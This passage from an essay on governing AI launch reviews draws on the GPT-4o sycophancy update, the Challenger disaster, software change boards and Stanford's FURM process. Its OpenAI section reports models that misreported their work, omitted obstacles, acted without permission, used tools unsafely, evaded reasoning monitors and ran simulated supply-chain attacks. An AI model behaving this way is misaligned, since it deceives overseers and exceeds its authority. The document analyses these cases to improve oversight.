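The update then went through the usual review. It did well in automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' vague objection and launched the update, a decision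 it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were bound to miss the problem because they measured what users liked. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model would score better. Reviewers can check any favorable result for this weakness by asking whether the fault they fear would raise the score.

Small trials also include few of the people a fault can hurt most. If one user in 1,000 seeks advice during a mental health crisis, a trial with 10,000 users includes about ten such users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would reach about 500,000 such users.

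OpenAI announced several changes to its launch criteria:

- Reviewers would explicitly approve the model's behavior at each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block it, even if nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good.
- Some users could volunteer to try new versions before launch.
- The company would give more weight to hands-on testing, and add tests for flattery.
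- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

The first change matters most because it lets a reviewer's judgment stop a system that has passed its tests. The testers did not need a veto, which could let one person block every version over a complaint as vague as "slightly off." Flattery is easy to spot once someone is looking for it, so a hold of two or three days would have been enough for somebody to sit down with the testers, collect the conversations that had bothered them and write 50 similar prompts. An approver who had to give written reasons for overriding the testers would also have had to explain how users' approval answered a complaint about the model's manner.

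### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on that flight, and the engineers expected the seals to be colder than 30°F this time.

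NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, pointing out that a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F and that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's people left the call to talk among themselves. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, over the objections of the engineers who knew the seals best. The NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol had first recommended against launching.

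Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the burden of proof had been reversed. In a normal review Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that they were not, which nobody could have done with so little experience of cold launches.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their charts mostly showed flights with damaged seals. The commission looked at all the flights with known results and found damage on all four that launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 that launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, but the engineers might have produced it if the review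 had given them a day to prepare instead of a few hours.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules, contrary to the common view that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule, but that what they accepted as normal had shifted. Engineers first found seal damage in 1981, although the design was supposed to allow none. They analyzed it, decided it was tolerable and flew again. Each time worse damage appeared and the shuttle came back safely, they widened the range of damage they accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

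The main objection to Vaughan's reading is that it leaves out power. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued this in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. Thiokol's engineers had not come to accept a launch in that cold. They objected, and managers with an important customer to satisfy overruled them. Perrow's objection is convincing for the evening before the launch, but it doesn't explain why NASA had been flying with damaged seals for four years, which Vaughan's reading explains better.

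The two readings require different precautions. If standards drift, an organization needs a record of its exceptions and someone who notices when they accumulate. If managers override experts, it needs approvers whom those managers can't pressure.

Drift is a particular danger when most systems are harmless. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious flaw that a review would catch. A company that skipped ten reviews would have about a 60% chance of releasing no flawed model. If that happened, its staff would remember ten skipped reviews that did no damage. This supports Campbell's concern about precedent. It also supports the view of David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, that a board should not accept a launch without the required review even if the model turned out to be safe.

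An organization can keep the burden of proof on the people who want to launch by making it a rule that a system does not launch if the evidence is inconclusive. The chair can also watch which side is asked for numbers. If every question goes to the people who object, the burden has already shifted to them. The organization can also require managers to have new evidence before they reverse a technical expert's advice against a launch, and to show the approver both the original advice and the reversed version. This rule would have helped Thiokol's engineers.

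### Which countermeasures stop which failures

| Countermeasure | Where it helps most | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block on release without approval | Skipped reviews | An administrator switches it off, or a partner runs its own copy |
| Protected dissent | Problems that staff have noticed but are afraid to report | Staff have money or careers to lose, or nobody acts on what they say |
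| Right of appeal to the board | Executives who overrule advice or withhold it | The directors know only what executives tell them |
| Logged exceptions | Standards that slip gradually | Nobody reads the log |
| Approvers whose pay does not depend on the launch | Rushed reviews, and pressure to ignore warnings | Everyone owns shares in the company |

A technical block prevents a team from launching a system without the board's approval. When the board approves a system, it issues a digital certificate that lists the exact version, the permitted users and an expiry date. The servers check the certificate each time and allow access only if everything matches. Whoever issues the certificates must not work for the team that wants to launch.

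Rumman Chowdhury, who led an AI ethics team at Twitter, said in Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* that safety staff in a policy or research department "have to be invited to the product table." A block also solves this problem, because the product team has to invite them if it can't launch without their certificate.

Blocks cause trouble in emergencies. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office has to repair a security hole in its claims drafter on a Friday afternoon. The repair creates a new version, so the certificate no longer matches and the drafter stops. Caseworkers can write the letters by hand for a few days, so the office can wait for the board. A hospital that relies on a system overnight may not be able to wait. It needs an emergency certificate that a named person can issue, expires after perhaps 72 hours, and goes into the log automatically.

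The log lets an organization count its exceptions. Each entry needs the rule, the reason, the person who allowed the exception and its end date. Someone also has to act on the count. The board could require a more senior approver for a second exception to the same rule within a year, and after a third, it would have to either change the rule openly or enforce it. Under such a policy, NASA would have needed a much harder discussion to waive the restriction on the shuttle's seals six times.

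Neither measure would have stopped the GPT-4o update, which had been approved. Such cases depend on people speaking up and approvers listening. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose money by speaking up. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had agreed not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed, only to avoid losing shares he had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his shares instead, according to Fortune (2024). Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause should never have existed and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then dropped the terms. Even if a company never uses such a clause, the threat of losing savings may keep people quiet.

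California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report one, and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter. Quarterly reporting suits slow problems better than a launch that is days away. The law also does little for a tester with a vague worry about a chatbot's tone, because that is not a catastrophic danger. The testers of the GPT-4o update do not seem to have been afraid to speak, and OpenAI heard their objection before going ahead.

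A right of appeal lets a reviewer take a refusal to the directors after an executive overrules it. The appeal should pause the launch for a fixed time, such as five working days, so that it reaches the directors before the release. OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows two limits of relying on directors. The directors lacked information. Toner learned that ChatGPT existed from screenshots on Twitter, and McCauley testified that the directors could not trust what they were told enough to make informed decisions. They also lacked support. When they fired Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft worked to restore him, and the directors who opposed him gave way.

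Toner testified that the directors who fired Altman were worried more about his leadership than about ChatGPT's safety. The firing still suggests that dismissing a chief executive is a poor substitute for the power to halt a single release, which the nonprofit's committee at OpenAI now has. A board with that power can stop a launch without putting the whole company at risk.

Pay is the hardest of the five to fix at a company that rewards its staff with shares. At the trial, one OpenAI employee who had worked on safety testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyer suggested that Brockman's could exceed $30 billion. OpenAI's valuation was then $852 billion. An approver who owned one ten-thousandth of the company would have a stake of about $85 million. A launch that raised the valuation by 1% would add about $850,000 to it, so removing launch bonuses would do little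 to change that person's incentives.

Owning shares can encourage approvers to favor a launch, because the gain comes quickly and is fairly likely, while a disaster is unlikely and may mostly harm strangers. Shares can also make approvers cautious, since a disaster would wipe out much of their value. A company can pay its approvers a fixed salary and no shares, though it may then struggle to hire people who could earn millions elsewhere. A cheaper alternative is to require a second signature on high-risk launches from someone who owns no shares and whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

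## Find out whether the reviews work

An organization can see only part of what a launch review achieves. If an approver refuses a system, nobody learns what harm or good it would have done. If an approved system causes no trouble, it might have been just as safe without the review. Clear evidence appears only when an approved system fails, after it has harmed people.

Approval rates don't show whether reviews work. Two companies could each approve 97 of every 100 systems, one because its teams know the conditions, test against them and withdraw weak systems before the meeting, and the other because its approver signs whatever arrives.

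The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, studied more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live computer systems in 2019. Many firms sent major changes to a change advisory board for approval before they went live. According to the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide and suggested that many act more as "flight control".

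That suspicion is reasonable, but the numbers don't prove it. The firms deployed nearly 68,000 major changes, which caused 2,600 incidents. Suppose the boards had approved all of these and refused about 7,600 others, or one in ten of the changes they reviewed. If every refused change would have caused an incident, the boards prevented almost three incidents for each one that happened. If the refused changes were no riskier than the rest, the boards prevented about 290 incidents and held up some 7,300 harmless changes.

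Comparing reviewed and unreviewed systems is also misleading. Major changes generally got more scrutiny, yet 3.8% of them led to an incident, against 1.6% of all changes. The scrutiny probably didn't cause the failures, since firms scrutinize complicated changes more, and those are more likely to fail. Comparisons between organizations have the opposite bias, making reviews look more effective than they are. The FCA found fewer incidents per change at firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old. But firms with less outdated technology also did better, and a well-run firm may have both.

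### Gates in product development

Robert Cooper, who devised the stage-gate model, has studied whether companies with good gates sell more successful products. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports a survey of 211 businesses with median sales of $1 billion. Respondents rated their own new-product results on three scales from 0 to 10: profit relative to research spending, performance against sales targets, and performance against profit targets. The best performers scored at least 7 on two scales and at least 4 on the third. The worst scored 3 or less on at least two.

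| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| A defined process from idea to launch | 90% | 44.4% |
| The business really uses its process | 60% | 18.5% |
| Written go/kill criteria for each gate | 85% | About 25% |
| Objective decisions based on facts | Just over half | 14.8% |

Nearly three quarters of the businesses had a formal process, but in about half of them gate meetings didn't produce decisions and served mainly as project updates. Only 37.3% said their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions.

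These differences are large, but the same people judged both the practices and the results, and a manager whose products are selling well may rate the meetings that approved them generously. Success could also have led to the careful gates, because a profitable business can afford them. The best performers made up only 12.9% of the sample, or at most 27 businesses, and the percentages reported for them are all multiples of five, which fits a group of about 20. The researchers recruited respondents through the contacts of two organizations, including their own institute, and they have a commercial interest in Stage-Gate, a registered trademark. None of the results concerns harm to anyone outside the company.

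Strict gates may also harm novel products. *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) reports a survey of 120 projects that had used stage-gate processes. Repeatedly enforcing strict, objective criteria made projects less flexible. Teams on inflexible projects learned less, especially where technology was changing quickly, and novel products did worse in the market when their teams had failed to learn. Letting projects pass gates conditionally did not reduce the problem.

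This weakens the case for fixed conditions for AI systems, which are often novel and depend on fast-changing technology. A team held to a test it chose a year ago may keep improving its score after discovering that the test measures the wrong thing. The study is a reason to make bad conditions easy to change openly, but not to drop conditions altogether, because Sethi and Iqbal measured market performance. A company with strict gates might sell fewer novel products and also hurt fewer people, and an approver could reasonably prefer that.

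Companies may be able to avoid some of these drawbacks by adapting their gates. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, found that companies that did so gained efficiency without giving up much novelty. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) argue that many companies still use decision systems designed for a slower world, and that the challenge now is to learn as fast as possible. That advice suits a low-risk product such as shampoo better than an AI agent, because learning quickly from customers means exposing them to problems the company hasn't yet found.

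### Approval boards for software

Software engineers have data on whether approval by people outside a team prevents failures. *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, sorted survey respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers. It used four measures: how often they release software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail.

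In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data supported the possible explanation that slow approval leads teams to release changes less often and in larger batches, which carry more risk. Respondents who had a clear process, in which they knew the steps and expected a timely answer, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

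This result is weaker evidence against release boards than it looks, because the measures favor it. Three of the four measures are about speed, so an approval that takes a week lowers a team's score even if it prevents a disaster. The fourth, failure rate, is very coarse. Respondents chose among six bands, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. A board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would leave its organization in that band, which also includes both of the FCA's failure rates, 3.8% and 1.6%.

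DORA also surveyed people at a single point in time, so its data can't show whether the board or the poor performance came first. DORA itself says that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. It recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to share the survey, which probably brought in mostly people already familiar with its preferred methods.

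The FCA reached a similar conclusion about batch size from firms' own records. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. It also found that emergency changes, which go through a faster approval, caused a new incident only 1.5% of the time. But staff often make an emergency change while an incident is already open and may not log a second one, so this figure doesn't show that faster approval is just as safe.

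A more basic objection is that an ordinary software change has little in common with the launch of a hazardous AI system. Engineers usually notice a bad change within hours and can restore the old version, and a large firm has many chances to learn because it makes thousands of changes a year. The harm from an AI system may take months to appear, affect strangers and be impossible to undo. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change. This works well for catching coding mistakes, but that colleague is badly placed to decide how much risk the public should bear.

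DORA would probably accept much of this. *Streamlining change approval*, its guidance on the subject, warns against treating all changes alike and keeps a role for boards in decisions that weigh business risk against an earlier launch. In a survey by the consultancy Forrester, reported in *The New Change Management*, sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with better availability, business results or failure rates, but effective change management in general was associated with much better availability. The software evidence is therefore a good argument against sending 200 routine systems a year to a release board, but it has little bearing on the few systems that could do serious damage.

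### Stanford's FURM assessments

Stanford Health Care has published a list of the AI proposals it reviewed and what happened to each, which is rare. Its data science team assesses proposals in three stages, using a process called FURM (fair, useful and reliable AI models). In the first stage, the team defines the problem, simulates how much the model would help given the staff available to act on its output, projects the finances, and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical concerns. The second stage covers how to deploy the model, and the third covers how to monitor it and measure its effects. Hospital and medical school leaders review the reports every month.

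Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, described the first six proposals.

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Financial projection | Moved to implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatient care | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
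| Identifying sepsis that patients acquire in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |

Only two of the six proposals went ahead, so the review did stop projects, but the stated reasons were mostly financial. The heart attack model would have reached too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer proposal required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group of patients, and the sepsis model's errors were too expensive relative to its benefits.

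The ethics interviews raised concerns about all six proposals, including the two that advanced. Better billing codes, for instance, could increase patients' out-of-pocket costs. The arterial disease model was meant to help find missed cases among patients who were not white men, but most of the people it would screen were white. Callahan and colleagues say that leaders favored projects whose ethical problems the hospital could monitor or fix. The review therefore worked much like one of Cooper's gates, directing money and staff to the most promising projects. Choosing projects this way is worthwhile because putting one model into use can cost more than $200,000, but it provides little evidence about whether the review would stop a dangerous model.

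Staffing can also affect the approval rate. The team could complete one assessment a month and wanted two under way at a time, so each would take about two months. Each stage counts as a separate assessment, so a project that needs all three stages uses three of the year's twelve assessments. Even if every proposal were excellent, the team could take only four a year through the full process.

The share of refusals also depends on which systems need an assessment. If easy cases skip the review, the share rises even if the reviewers are no stricter. Stanford's HEAL-AI lab, which handles the ethics part, describes the assessment in *Our Process* as a requirement for proposed AI tools. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Stanford's screening process exempts some, such as a tool that transcribes Zoom meetings.

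The 2024 paper can't show whether Stanford made the right choices. It reports no patient outcomes for the two approved uses, and the rejected heart attack model might have got some patients treated sooner. The third stage could supply part of the answer, because the team can measure a model's effect by introducing it for some patients, chosen at random, and not others. If Stanford compared those results with the simulations for 20 approved models, it would learn how far to trust its forecasts.

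### Responsible-AI reviews inside companies

Research on companies' own reviews has focused on tools and the people who use them. For most of the tools they reviewed, Kuehnert and colleagues found no sign of validation, even though they counted a hypothetical case study as validation. They warn that unvalidated tools can create a false sense of assurance. A review that relies on a completed checklist may be no better informed than it would be without one.

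Interviews give some idea of what doing the work is like. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for ethics in product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around launches and to express their concerns in the metrics those companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Such interviews can explain why a review fails, but not how often. People frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk, and nobody compared the resulting products.

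### Two delays and a canceled release at OpenAI

Frontier developers publish little about the launches they stop. Not For Private Gain quotes Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

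The committee therefore has more effect than its two formal requests suggest. Asking for missing evidence effectively puts a launch on hold, and teams that expect questions may prepare better. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long, or whether the models changed in the meantime. A two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay to retrain a model would each count as one delay. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the committee had used its powers. That report was due about a year after the October 2025 restructuring.

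OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

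The model was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when the work gets hard. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described the difficulty of finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness."

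This is good evidence that OpenAI's review can reject a model. The tests found specific faults, and the company turned the model down even though it had planned a launch and customers would have paid for the improvement. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had given favorable numbers more weight than its testers' judgment when it reviewed the GPT-4o update.

The refusal was also easier than most. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a very capable model to sell. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol model with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company had also released a smaller model from the same generation as GPT-6.1 Astra. It was under unusual pressure to look careful, too. Training of its strongest models was still paused after that month's containment failure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive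 behavior*, OpenAI had just told The New York Times that its agents had targeted two US government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. The same test results might have led to a different decision if OpenAI had been under less pressure or behind a competitor.

After canceling the release, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior, Engadget reported. ITPro noted that OpenAI didn't say whether it would continue testing the model internally. Outsiders can't tell from the press accounts whether the Safety Advisory Group, an executive or Kolter's committee stopped the release.

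The next approval makes the standard harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card as saying that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported its work. The model also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

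One reason OpenAI had given for refusing GPT-6.1 was that the model reported poorly on its own work. The new model may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but the passages Zvi quotes compare it with GPT-6 Astra. That model is a questionable baseline, because the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out simulated, unauthorized attacks on software supply chains, according to Mint. OpenAI could clear up much of the doubt by publishing results from the same tests for the new model, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with the score each had to reach.

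Other known refusals to launch have also turned out to be delays. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, then released it in full nine months later. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos two months after the restricted preview. A delay can be valuable if the developer uses it to fix something. But a list of delayed models doesn't show how many others should have been delayed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't show this either, because they assess the company's reasoning and not its record of stopping launches.

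### What an organization can measure

An organization can learn much more about its own reviews than outsiders can. It can start with six measures.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launches reviewed | Compare the systems in use with the approvals on file | Nobody knows about some of the systems |
| Changes made because of review | Compare the version submitted with the version launched, and ask the team what it would have changed anyway | Teams leave easy faults for reviewers to find |
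| Overrides | Count the launches that went against written advice, and follow what happened to them | Reviewers stop objecting when they expect to lose |
| Waiting time | Count the days from a complete file to a decision, for each risk tier | Reviewers can shorten it by reading less |
| Later incidents | Trace each incident to its approval, and check whether the file contained a warning | Serious incidents are rare, and users may not report them |
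| Planted test cases | Put known faults into review files and count how many the reviewers find | Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted faults |

The measures work best together. If waiting time falls by half and reviewers still find as many planted faults, the process has improved, but if they find far fewer, they are probably skimming. Nobody's bonus should depend on a single measure, because a board rewarded for refusals would soon refuse more systems.

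DORA also suggests asking team members whether they know the steps to approval and expect to complete them in a reasonable time. Kolter's testimony indicates that it would be useful to count how often reviewers asked for missing evidence and to record what the answers changed.

Later incidents are the most important measure and the slowest to collect. Suppose the rate of serious incidents is 4% (p₁) for systems given a light review and 2% (p₂) for those given a thorough one. If an organization assigns systems to the two kinds of review at random and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² systems in each group, or about 1,140. A board that now holds 20 full reviews a year would need more than a century if it split those systems between the two groups.

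A regulator or an industry group could pool records from many organizations, as the FCA did. A single organization has to rely more on planted faults, which give results sooner. A full review takes 40 hours, so putting one fault into a real file, with the team's agreement, adds less work than reviewing an entirely fictional file. Someone outside the board could replace a test result with one from an older version, or remove the results for a small group of users. That person keeps a list of the faults and corrects the file before the approver decides.

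If the board plants faults in ten of its 20 files a year and reviewers find eight, the true detection rate could be as low as 49%, by the same 95% standard as the benefits office's sampling plan. Finding 24 of 30 over three years would raise that lower bound to about 64%. Knowing which kinds of fault reviewers miss may be more useful than knowing the rate. Reviewers who spot every arithmetic mistake but never notice a missing group of users need a different checklist or a different colleague to work with.

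The board can test its forecasts too. The head of appeals at the benefits office predicted that caseworkers would grow less careful, and the office can check this with the 30 drafts it plants each month. But one month's sample is small. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 60%, caseworkers would catch 18 drafts instead of 21, a difference that could easily be chance. The office would have to combine several months of results to see a slow decline.

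The board should also follow the systems it refuses, because otherwise it can't discover that its conditions are too strict. It can record whether the team fixed the fault and returned, and whether another organization launched something similar and how that went. If a system only makes predictions, the board can get better evidence by running the refused version silently on live cases. If most refused systems meet the conditions when tested on several thousand real cases, the board has been refusing good systems and should change its tests or its sample sizes.
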